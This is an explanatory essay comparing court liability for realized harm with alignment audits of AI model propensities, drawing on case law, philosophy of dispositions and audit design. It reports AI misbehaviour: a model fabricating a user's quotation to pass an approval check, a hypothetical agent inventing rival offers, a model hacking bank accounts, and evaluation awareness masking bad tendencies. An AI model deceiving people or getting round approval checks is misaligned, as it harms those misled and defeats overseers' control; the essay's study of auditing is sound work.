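# Legal liability for realized harm and audits of AI model propensities

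## What do courts judge, and what do alignment audits judge?

Legal liability is a duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment for something one did or is responsible for. Courts usually impose it after one person's act has harmed another, when a judge or jury decides what happened and who is responsible. An alignment audit is a structured investigation, before or around the release of an AI model, of whether the model tends to act in unwanted ways, such as deceiving people, sabotaging work or breaking rules. In this field, "alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The auditors put the model into invented situations and watch what it does.

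Courts and alignment auditors judge different things, and a finding by one does not translate directly into a finding by the other. But their judgments are now connected in several ways. Auditors score models on whether they deceive users or help with fraud, and both deception and fraud have long legal histories. Legislators in California and New York have described some risks from advanced models by comparison with crimes. A company that audits its model may later have to explain the results to a judge.

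### The parts of a legal wrong

Lawyers break a typical wrong into elements, and whoever brings the case must prove each one. The first is a duty, which a person may owe to particular people or to everyone. The second is an act or omission that breaches that duty. Many wrongs also require a state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The remaining elements are harm and causation, which links the breach to the harm. If the case succeeds, the court orders a remedy, which may be compensation, an order to stop, a fine or prison.

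Under criminal law, the state prosecutes and punishes people for forbidden acts, usually on proof of a mental element. Tort law covers civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Under regulation, officials set rules in advance and can enforce them whether or not anyone has been injured.

Negligence is probably the most important tort for AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how it might apply to them in the United States. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company releases a general-purpose model, and months later a user tells it to pursue a harmless-looking goal such as making money.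 The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the company intended or predicted. To recover their losses from the developer, the account holders would have to show that a careful company would have guarded against this kind of malfunction, that this company did not, and that its lapse led to the theft. The court would judge the company's conduct, and would consider the model's conduct as a step in how the company's lapse caused the losses.

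Such a claim can fail on any of its elements. Courts typically refuse damages for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen. Causation may be even harder to prove. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login details are stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one. In special cases, courts drop some of the elements. Under strict liability, a defendant who stores explosives in a populated area pays for the damage they cause even after taking all due care, but the plaintiff must still prove that damage occurred.

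Deceit, the civil form of fraud, has more elements than negligence. In most common-law countries (those where judges' decisions make much of the law, such as England and the United States), the claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact, and either knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. The claimant must also prove that the defendant intended the claimant to act on the statement, and that the claimant did so and suffered a loss as a result.

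### How an alignment audit works

Auditors choose a behaviour, such as lying to a customer, and build scenarios in which it could occur. Each scenario gives the model a role, a task, perhaps some tools, and people to deal with, usually played by another AI model. The auditors run the scenarios many times because the model can respond differently to the same situation. They then grade transcripts of what the model wrote and did. Often a separate AI model does the grading, and people review a sample. Finally, the auditors report how often the behaviour appeared and give examples.

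Developers publish such results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a large automated audit. The company's staff used a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions to run about 4,100 sessions for each model they compared. In each session, an investigator model probed the model under study. The investigator could write the standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including cooperation with fraud and acting without required human approval.

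Anthropic's staff judged Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and better than two other recent models. Most of the figures behind that verdict are average scores on a scale up to 10, so they combine how often a behaviour occurred with how bad it was. The judge model also scores transcripts on dimensions that have little to do with their subject, so a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend on which scenarios are on the list, and Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models tested on the same list. They do not estimate how many customers either model will deceive next year.

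Anthropic also judged the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low", up from "very low" earlier. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. No published formula converts the audit scores into this judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next model in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that such risk judgments remain "a function of vibes", meaning that the staff gather a great deal of data and then decide. He thought most of the decisions were good, and tentatively agreed with "low". Alignment auditors have no agreed equivalent of a court's standard of proof. In a civil case the claimant must show that each element is more likely than not, and in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

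Alignment audits judge a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do in a stated range of situations. Much of the testing before release measures only what a model can do, which is not evidence of what it would do. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5, its staff mainly asked whether the model's skill at long and difficult tasks would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. They said their summary did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

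Some of the material in the September card looks more like what judges are used to, because it concerns specific acts, at known times, involving real systems and people. Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company and found rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, of Fable 5.1 working around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied the check by making up a quotation from the user.

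### Where the two judgments differ

| | Typical court case | Alignment audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgment | A particular act or omission | A tendency |
| Time | After harm | Before release |
| Circumstances | One real context | Many simulated contexts |
| Subject | A person or company | A model that is no legal person and runs in many copies |

Both columns describe ordinary cases and have exceptions. A judge who sets bail has to consider what the defendant might do, and the invented quotation was an act that occurred during real use.

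A court spends days on a single negotiation, hearing what each side knew and what people in that trade expect of one another. Auditors cover thousands of situations and know each of them less well, but unlike a court, they can change one detail and run the situation again. They also choose the situations. Anthropic's staff pick scenarios they expect to be revealing or dangerous, and acknowledge that these do not match the distribution of real use.

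A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building AI systems to follow legal rules, notes that AI systems do not currently have that status. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once, each with different instructions and for a different customer. This is convenient for an auditor, because a finding about the file bears on every copy, at least where the instructions are similar. But a court cannot treat the model as a defendant, so the judge has to look to whoever built it, deployed it or gave it instructions, and ask what that person or company did wrong.

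The mental element is difficult for the same reason. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent and *mens rea*, which were developed for humans, may not suit AI systems. An auditor can record that a model wrote something false while the correct figure was in its files, but cannot establish from the transcript alone whether the model knew the statement was false in the sense required for deceit.

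### The purchasing agent

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. A manufacturing company wants to use a purchasing agent, an AI model that negotiates prices with suppliers by e-mail, largely on its own. Before deploying it, the company has auditors run it through 10,000 simulated negotiations, with another model playing the supplier. In 30 of them, the agent makes a false statement of fact, such as claiming that a rival has offered the same part for less when there is no such offer. Because the supplier is simulated, nobody has lost money.

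A court could say very little about this. The first element of deceit, a false statement, is present 30 times. But only another model received the statements, so no person relied on them and no loss followed. A court would look for knowledge among the company's staff, who did not know what the agent would write and were running the test to find out. A negligence claim also fails because there was no injury, and running the test looks more like care than carelessness. Prosecutors can sometimes charge an attempt that hurt no one, but they would still need a person who was trying to cheat somebody.

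The auditors have much more to work with. They can report that the agent made a false statement in 0.3% of the negotiations in this set. They can read the 30 transcripts for a pattern, perhaps a tight budget or a supplier who refuses to move, and they can run last year's version of the agent through the same scenarios to see whether it did better. If the rate held in real use, a company with 100,000 negotiations a year would send out false statements in about 300 of them. (Whether it would hold is an empirical matter, and far from certain.)

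Even so, before anyone can judge whether 0.3% is acceptable, somebody has to set and justify a tolerated rate, meaning the frequency of the unwanted act that a rule or an auditor will accept. No finite number of clean test runs could show that an agent had met a tolerated rate of zero, which one might propose because it would be the right rate for an honest human buyer.

Suppose the company then releases the agent, and a real supplier cuts its price by $20,000 because the agent invented a rival offer. The supplier has lost money and has someone to sue. A claim for deceit would concern one statement in one negotiation. The company could answer that no person there knew the statement was false, and the court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. The company would gain little by proving that the agent told the truth in the other 99.7% of its negotiations, because the supplier's loss came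 from this one.

The frequency matters if the supplier alleges negligence instead. The court would then have to decide whether a reasonable company would have released an agent with that record, and both sides would argue over the rate of 3 in 1,000. A negligence claim also faces an obstacle, because the general duty of care covers injury to people and property, and courts are more reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

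### Liability, yardsticks and evidence

Whether a court would impose liability for a model's conduct is a separate question from whether an audit can measure that conduct against a legal standard, but discussions of cases like this one easily confuse the two. Someone who argues that legal standards have no place in an audit because no court would punish a model for lying to an imaginary supplier is treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. An auditor who reports that the agent "committed fraud" 30 times makes the opposite mistake, treating a score against a legal rule as a conviction.

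Under ordinary tort law, a court could not hold anyone liable for the purchasing agent's tendencies before its release, because the model cannot be a defendant and the company has injured nobody. Legislators could allow penalties without an injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues separate three ways of pushing developers towards care: rules they must follow in advance, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages once harm has occurred. Only damages require an injury. A statute might forbid companies to release a negotiating agent whose measured rate of false statements exceeds some figure, and a regulator could then fine a company that ignored it. The breach would still be the company's act of releasing the agent, which would be unlawful because of the agent's tendency.

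Legal rules could serve as a standard for judging a model's tendencies even if nobody is liable. Kolt and colleagues describe designing AI systems to follow the rules that would bind them if they were human, whether or not those rules legally apply to them. In one example, similar to the purchasing agent, a system that markets a product should refrain from fraudulent representations. They see some support for the idea in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which both refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

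In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that earlier writers mostly saw law as an umpire who calls a foul when a system misbehaves, and neglected its possible role as a coach whose example AI systems could learn from. An auditor who marks 10,000 transcripts against the law of misrepresentation doesn't fit either role exactly. She applies the rule much as an umpire would, but she reports a count and has no penalty to impose. This seems coherent, but the count is harder to interpret when some elements of the rule, such as the speaker's knowledge or the listener's loss, have no obvious counterpart in a simulation. A good score would also leave some questions open. Kolt and colleagues themselves call compliance with law a "lower bound", and an agent can bargain lawfully in ways that would embarrass its owner if they became public.

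Audit findings may matter in later legal proceedings. Suppose the supplier who lost $20,000 sues and its lawyers obtain the audit report. They would use it to show what the company knew when it released the agent, without asking the court to judge 10,000 imaginary negotiations. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that public warnings by AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgment of the dangers, tend to make serious misuse of a model legally foreseeable. A company's own count of 30 false statements would be more specific than any such warning. The report could also help the defence if it showed that the company had looked for the problem, found it to be rare and added a safeguard before release.

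Skipping the audit would not necessarily reduce a company's legal risk. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so once careful developers routinely audit their agents, a company's failure to do so may count against it. It is uncertain how far courts will accept any of this. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models.

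## Why does the law usually wait for an act, and often for a harm?

A buyer who would cheat a supplier given the chance, but hasn't done so, has committed no crime and owes no damages. The state has to show that he did something before it can punish him, and the supplier usually has to show that he harmed her before she can win damages. Lawmakers readily relax the requirement of harm, and many kinds of crime involve no injury to anyone, but they hardly ever relax the requirement of an act. In the US Supreme Court's *Powell v. Texas* (1968), a case about public drunkenness, Justice Hugo Black cited a leading scholar who had found only one instance of criminal responsibility without any act in all of Anglo-American law.

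### The act

The main American authority on this requirement is the Supreme Court's *Robinson v. California* (1962). Police in Los Angeles stopped Robinson, who was doing nothing illegal at the time, and saw scabs and needle marks on his arms. California law made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least 90 days in jail. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Robinson either for using narcotics in the city or for being an addict while he was there. The judge explained that addiction was a continuing offence, for which the police could arrest a person "at any time before he reforms". The jury found Robinson guilty without specifying the ground.

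Six of the eight justices who took part voted to overturn the conviction. They held that imprisoning a person for addiction, even if he had never touched a drug within the state, was cruel and unusual punishment, which the US Constitution forbids. The majority opinion treated addiction as an illness. A short sentence made no difference, since even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. Justice John Harlan was not prepared to call addiction an illness, but he reached the same result for a different reason. He wrote that addiction alone is no more than a "compelling propensity to use narcotics", so California was punishing a "bare desire to commit a criminal act".

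Justice Tom Clark argued in dissent that buying or possessing narcotics does no harm to society in itself, and that states punish it because of the harm it may lead to. He thought early addiction posed the same kind of threat, so a state should be able to deter it too. Clark would be right if future harm were all that mattered. The difference must be that possession is something a person does on a particular occasion and could have avoided doing.

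*Powell* limited *Robinson*. Police in Austin, Texas, had arrested Leroy Powell for being drunk in public, and a county court fined him $50. His lawyer argued that Powell was an alcoholic who could not help it. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four justices, answered that Texas had punished Powell for appearing in public drunk on one occasion, and that the only question under *Robinson* is whether the accused "has committed some act". Marshall treated whether the act was in some sense involuntary as a separate question and left it to the states.

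Justice Byron White cast the fifth vote to uphold the fine, because Powell had not shown that he was unable to stay off the streets that night. But he disliked Marshall's distinction. Punishing an addict for using drugs, he wrote, "convicts for addiction under a different name". He compared the distinction to forbidding convictions for having flu but allowing them for running a fever.

The most recent of these cases is the US Supreme Court's *City of Grants Pass, Oregon v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass fined people for camping on public property and could jail repeat offenders for up to 30 days. Lower federal courts had stopped the city from enforcing these rules against people with nowhere else to sleep. The justices sided with the city, six to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that the rules punish an action and not a status, because they apply to anyone who camps, whether a homeless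 person, a backpacker or a protesting student. The dissenters thought that punishing homeless people for sleeping outside when they have nowhere else to go is much the same as punishing them for being homeless.

Gorsuch also noted that in 62 years the Court had never again used *Robinson* to block a criminal law. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, the majority reduced *Robinson* to a one-off that applies only to laws punishing status alone. The majority did not overrule the case, although Justice Clarence Thomas had urged the Court to do so.

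The constitutional protection is therefore narrow, but the law's general practice of requiring an act is old. Gorsuch quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that a complete crime needed "both a will and an act". The act can be as minor as pitching a tent.

An alignment audit partly fits this tradition because it examines acts. The officers in Los Angeles inferred a condition from marks on a man's arms, but auditors who test a purchasing agent watch it write e-mails, and the 30 false statements in the earlier example are things that it did. However, the agent did not make those statements in real negotiations. A criminal court punishes an act, while the auditors treat the statements as a sample from which to draw a conclusion about negotiations that have not taken place.

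### The harm

A careless act alone does not make someone liable in negligence. Lord Macmillan said in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case on which modern British negligence law rests, that the law "takes no cognizance of carelessness in the abstract".

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this rule to a hard case in *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007). Employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques. *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, the law firm Pinsent Masons' account of the same litigation, describes these as patches of thickening on the membrane that covers the lungs. They rarely show within 20 years of exposure and normally cause no symptoms. But they indicate that asbestos fibres have entered the body, and the fibres can separately cause severe disease. The workers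 sued over the plaques, the risk of future illness and their anxiety about it.

The workers lost. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of the ruling, none of the three complaints (symptomless plaques, the risk of illness, and worry about that risk) counts as damage. New Law Journal's *Pleural plaques* (2008) reports that Lord Hoffmann understood damage as being worse off, which a physical change alone need not involve. The workers had also argued that the three complaints together made up an injury. The answer was that several things that are not injuries cannot add up to one, which the legal scholar Robert Stevens called "wholly unsurprising" in *Johnston v NEI* (2007), a note he circulated on the day of the judgment. One worker had become mentally ill from worry, which does count as an injury, but he lost because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen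 it.

*Rothwell* is still good law in England, but legislators elsewhere disliked the result. LawTeacher, a legal education site, points to a 2009 Scottish Act on asbestos-related conditions that lets people with pleural plaques sue. The Scottish Parliament declared the plaques to be an injury, but did not create a general right to damages for being at risk.

The American counterpart, the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), is closer to the subject of audits because it concerns a computer system with a known tendency to make mistakes. TransUnion, which sells credit reports, had offered lenders and shops a service that compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car in 2011,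 and the salesman refused because Ramirez was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A federal statute required credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and allowed consumers to claim damages for wilful violations without proving a loss. The jury awarded each person the same amount, more than $60 million in total, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million. But TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of these people's reports to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 people could claim damages over the inaccurate alerts. The majority compared the alerts in the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer had left in a desk drawer. Those 6,332 people's share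 of the reduced award was about $31 million, or roughly $4,900 each.

This decision is about who may sue in federal court, not the elements of negligence. The majority read the Constitution as requiring a concrete harm, even where Congress has given people a right to sue, and thought that federal courts have no general power to supervise private companies. The dissenters, led by Thomas, would have let anyone sue if TransUnion had broken a duty it owed them under the statute.

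Under the majority's opinion, a person who faces a future harm may still ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Damages are measured by a loss that has already happened, whereas a judge considering an injunction has to estimate the probability of a future harm. This matters for decisions about release, because a decision not to release a model is much closer to an injunction than to an award of damages.

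Even so, a private person has limited scope to sue before being harmed. If the audited rate holds, a supplier who expects one negotiation a year with the purchasing agent has a 0.3% chance of receiving a false statement that year. A judge would probably find that risk too small. Yet across all its negotiations in a year, the company is practically certain to mislead somebody. A court that hears one supplier at a time may never see this combined risk.

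### Crimes that need no injury

The Supreme Court majority illustrated the rule on damages with a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver. He swerves across the lanes behind her, but she gets home safely and so has no claim against him. A prosecutor could still charge him with ordinary traffic offences and, in many American states, with reckless endangerment. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft code that many legislatures have borrowed from, a person commits that crime by recklessly doing something that places or may place someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt.

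To convict someone of attempt, the prosecution must usually prove that the person intended to commit the full crime and did something towards it. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step", and the English statute requires something more than mere preparation. For conspiracy, agreeing with someone else to commit a crime can be enough, although many statutes also require one of the conspirators to take some step. In *Powell*, Black called these the offences "most heavily based on propensity" and pointed out that even they require an act.

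Under both the Code and English law, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that was impossible to complete. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has attempted theft, and someone who buys chalk from an undercover officer, believing it to be cocaine, has attempted to buy a drug. The law judges them on the facts as they believed them to be. So the lack of a real supplier in an audit would not by itself rule out comparing the purchasing agent's conduct to a crime. The comparison is weaker if the agent recognised the negotiation as a test, because someone who reaches into a pocket knowing it is empty is not trying to steal.

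These offences would apply more easily to people at an AI company than to a model. If managers released a model knowing that it was prone to give lethal medical advice, the release would be conduct, and a prosecutor might argue that it was reckless endangerment even before anyone had died. This argument is untested in court. The offences would not cover the purchasing agent, because it endangers only money.

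### Should luck matter?

The 1,853 people who could claim damages from TransUnion differed from the other 6,332 mainly in that a business had asked for their reports in the relevant months. The company had treated them all alike. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where people seem to deserve more or less blame because of events outside their control.

Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" (1979) is the standard discussion of how results affect blame. In one example, a lorry driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will have only a minor lapse to regret, though he was equally careless. Nagel thought that people cannot simply give up judging by results, but that such judgments conflict with the equally strong conviction that nobody is to blame for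 what he could not control. He did not believe the conflict could be resolved.

David Lewis discussed this question for criminal law in "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and effort, but only Dee hits. Many legal systems punish Dee far more severely, and Lewis found the usual explanations for this unconvincing. He suggested that the practice could be seen as a lottery. If courts openly made everyone who tried to kill draw a straw, and severely punished those who drew a short one, all equally guilty people would face equal risks, which is a kind of equal treatment. The existing system does something similar, except that the sentence depends on whether the bullet hits instead of on a straw. Lewis did not conclude that such a lottery is just, but he argued that if it is unjust, the reason cannot simply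 be that Dee and Dum receive different sentences.

Legislators are divided too. The Model Penal Code generally grades an attempt the same as the completed crime, except for the most serious crimes, where the difference in outcome is most striking.

If results are a matter of luck, an audit that ignores them is probably a fairer way to assign blame than a trial, but that doesn't settle who should bear the losses. If the lorry driver hits a child, somebody has to pay the medical bills, and it seems better for the driver to pay than the child's family, even if another driver was just as careless. This reasoning can justify a damages claim without any judgment about who is the worse person.

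Nagel described a second kind of luck, in the circumstances people face. Someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Criminal law does almost nothing to correct for this. To do so, judges would have to convict people for what they would have done in circumstances they never faced, and the act requirement prevents that. Auditors routinely correct for this kind of luck by giving a model a tight budget or an unsupervised server that it might not otherwise have encountered for months.

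### Which reasons carry over to a model?

If the only possible verdict is "do not release", nobody goes to prison or pays damages, so some of the reasons for waiting for an act or a harm barely apply.

One reason is respect for a person's freedom to choose otherwise. Powell testified that on the morning of his trial he had taken one drink and stopped because he had to be in court, though his lawyer then got him to say that he had no money for another. A man with a strong tendency may still hold back, and a state that punishes him in advance treats him as though he had already failed. This objection is much weaker for a model. If the purchasing agent makes false statements in 0.3% of negotiations, and each negotiation is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through 1,000 negotiations without making one is about 5%. Nobody has to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation,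 because it will take part in so many. White's complaint that the act is just the condition under another name also seems more accurate here than it was for Powell, if the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same from one negotiation to the next. Some philosophers think that AI systems may come to have interests of their own, but even then, refusing to release a model would not be the same as jailing it for a bad wish.

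Courts refuse damages for a bare risk partly because the money would go to many people who will never fall ill, and would be too little for the few who do. This reason doesn't apply to a decision against releasing a model, which awards no money to anyone. TransUnion's lawyers argued that time would show whether a risk turned into harm, and that the injured could sue then. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for damages. As an argument for releasing a model, it depends on whether someone can repair the harm afterwards and whether the developer could pay for it, so the economics of liability is relevant here.

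One reason to require an act is to limit state power, and this reason applies only partly to AI models. Black, quoting the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, remarked that there can hardly be anyone "who has never thought evil". If desires were enough for a conviction, officials could prosecute almost anyone they chose. A model has no private life to protect, and the state is not involved when a company's own staff decide against a release. But if a government agency makes the decision, an official who could block any model with "undesirable tendencies" would have great power over the company and, since people get information from these systems, over the public. A statute could reduce that danger by specifying the conduct that counts, such as false statements of fact to a supplier.

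*Robinson* does not require states to wait for an act before they take precautions. The majority said that a state might require addicts to undergo treatment, and even confine them for it. Civil commitment is one of several areas where courts already judge what a person is likely to do. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the majority, said the cruelty lay in "convicting the addict of a crime", not in the confinement. Clark replied that the label hardly mattered, because criminal and civil confinement were so similar in practice. His reply also applies to AI developers, since a ban is costly to a company that has spent a fortune training a model, even if the regulator calls the ban a precaution.

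Fair notice still matters when a regulator audits a model. People need to know a rule in advance so that they can follow it. Failing to warn a model does not wrong it, but its developer has a real grievance if the regulator sets the tolerated rate of the behaviour after seeing the results. The regulator should announce in advance which behaviour counts, how graders will score it, and how often it may occur. It need not publish the test scenarios, since a developer could then train the model to pass them.

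Of the reasons for requiring an act, the need for reliable proof applies to AI models with the least change. Black admitted that the reasons are hard to spell out, but the first he gave was that evidence of propensity is relatively unreliable and harder for a defendant to rebut. A similar worry lies behind the rule that generally keeps evidence of a person's character out of a trial. Black's second reason was the difficulty of telling daydreams from fixed intentions that might pose a real threat. Auditors face a similar difficulty when a model writes out a plan for a fraud, because it may be continuing what it treats as a story or may be about to carry out the plan.

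In one respect the auditors' evidence is much better than the evidence in *Powell*, because a developer that disputes a result can rerun the scenario, whereas nobody could rerun Powell's evening in Austin to see whether he would have acted differently with a little more money. A mistaken ban is also less serious than a mistaken prison sentence, so it would be reasonable to accept weaker proof than a criminal court requires. But a mistaken ban still harms people, including customers who would have benefited from the model, and a developer that cannot see the transcripts or question the grading has little chance to correct the mistake.

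Marshall's main complaint about the evidence in *Powell* was that nobody had properly tested it. The psychiatrist's useful testimony filled 12 pages of the transcript, and he called Powell's compulsion "exceedingly strong" but "not completely overpowering". The prosecution called no expert of its own and never asked him what he meant. Marshall refused to base a constitutional rule on that record. A regulator has a similar reason to ask for more evidence before imposing a ban when an audit report gives a single figure and nobody has questioned the auditors.

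## What does it mean to say that a model has a propensity?

An auditor who concludes that a purchasing agent tends to make false statements is describing a property the agent has even while idle. Philosophers call such a property, which shows itself under certain conditions, a disposition. Their usual example is fragility. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if it never breaks. An AI model's propensity is a disposition that comes in degrees, so philosophers' attempts to define dispositions help clarify what an audit result can mean.

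### Finks and masks

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) judged the obvious definition of a disposition "Simple indeed – but false", and credited the refutation to the philosopher C. B. Martin. Under this definition, which Lewis called the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M were C to occur. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped.

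Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire meets the definition of a live wire, because current would flow if a conductor touched it, yet it is dead as long as nothing does. On its reverse setting, the machine cuts off a live wire at the first touch, so the wire fails the definition although it is live. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis thought it was still fragile, because it is an exact copy of unprotected glasses from the same production line, and exact copies under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions.

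Lewis proposed a repair, on which a fragile glass has some internal property that would combine with a blow to cause breaking, provided that the glass kept the property for long enough. This solves the problem of finks, which remove the property, but not that of masks, which leave it in place and block its effect. Arsenic is still poisonous when someone swallows it with an antidote, and a glass in bubble wrap is still fragile. Mark Johnston raised this problem in 1992, and Alexander Bird called masks "antidotes" in 1998.

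Similar cases arise with AI systems. Suppose the purchasing agent's software checks every outgoing e-mail against the company's files and blocks any mention of a rival offer that the files don't contain. The filter masks the model's tendency to invent offers. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can also act as a mask if it is the only reason the model behaves well. An operator who transfers every conversation about weapons to a more cautious model has built something like a fink. And an auditor's long instruction to play a ruthless trader may create the tendency that the test was supposed to detect, much as Martin's machine makes a dead wire live.

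Safety training is a harder case because whatever makes a trained model refuse harmful requests is part of its weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask, which stops a disposition from showing, can be internal to the thing that has the disposition. If it can, the training may have only masked the model's disposition to help with harmful requests; otherwise, the training has removed it. The difference matters in practice when a developer publishes the weights, because a user could then try to train the refusals away.

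### A suitable proportion of situations

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argued that definitions of this kind still have problems after philosophers have dealt with finks and masks. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, a largely sympathetic commentary, sets out several of them. A sturdy concrete block might shatter if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force, but nobody would call it fragile. A crystal glass might survive one odd kind of fall and still be fragile. These definitions also don't capture how fragile something is, because a conditional is simply true or false.

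Their solution was to say that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C exactly when it would do M in a "suitable proportion" of C-cases, which are the specific ways C could occur. The crystal glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the possible falls, and the concrete block is not because it would break in too few. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of those falls.

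Vetter thought the proposal needed adjusting for chance. An object with a 99% chance of breaking whenever it falls, however it falls, is plainly fragile. Yet strictly speaking, there is no kind of fall in which it *would* break, because it might not. A disposition is called minkish, after the title of *Minkish dispositions*, if a thing has it even though it might not show it when the occasion comes. Language models fit this description because they usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an honest e-mail on one run and a false one on the next. Vetter proposed counting complete individual occasions instead of kinds of occasion. Each occasion turns out one way or the other, and fragility depends on the share in which the object breaks.

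An audit's finding has this form. The report that the purchasing agent made false statements in 30 of 10,000 simulated negotiations gives a proportion of cases. There are infinitely many possible negotiations, just as there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, so the proportion means nothing until someone says which cases count and how much. The auditor therefore has to state a situation mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of situation. If w₁ is the share of the first kind, r₁ is the rate of the act within that kind, and so on for n kinds, the overall rate is

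R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the shares add up to 1.

One of Manley and Wasserman's examples is Fred, who becomes violent on about a third of evenings. Suppose that he drinks on 40% of evenings, and that he is violent on 75% of those and 5% of the others. His overall rate is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.33. If he then moves to a village without a pub and drinks on only 10% of evenings, the rate falls to 0.12. Fred is now violent less often, but he is as likely as before to become violent on an evening when he drinks, and on an evening when he doesn't. An auditor who publishes only a model's overall rate leaves readers unable to tell whether a change in it comes from the model's behavior in each situation or from the mix of situations, and unable to work out what the rate would be under a different mix.

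### How much is suitable, and of what?

Vetter also asked what "suitable" means, and suitable for what. A fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases in which it is dropped, by her rough estimate, but in fewer than 1% of all situations, because it spends most of its time in a cupboard. Fred counts as disposed to violence at a proportion of one third. No single threshold fits all three figures, and she doubted that a word whose meaning varies so much could explain how people talk about dispositions.

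This is a serious difficulty for a theory of meaning, but less of one for an audit. An auditor cannot derive a threshold from the word "deceptive", but whoever has to make a decision can set a tolerated rate to suit it. An agent that makes false statements in 0.3% of negotiations is honest nearly all the time, but a company might still reasonably refuse to use it.

Labels such as "deceptive" and "power-seeking" also leave out the circumstances that trigger the behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conventional dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, from descriptions that state both the trigger and the response. It notes that the trigger for fragility is hard to specify, since it presumably includes striking but perhaps also twisting or shaking. If auditors average over every situation a model might meet, thousands of requests for recipes will bring the rate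 of deception close to zero. If they include only situations that encourage lying, the rate may be high but a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests AI agents in very particular circumstances. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two ways to complete it, one of which uses a safe tool. The scenarios are meant to separate what the agent tends to do from what it can do. But the safe tool returns an error every time, and the agent then receives messages that put it under increasing pressure. The resulting rate measures how often an agent chooses the other way when its safe option keeps failing, so it isn't an estimate for a workplace where the safe tool usually works.

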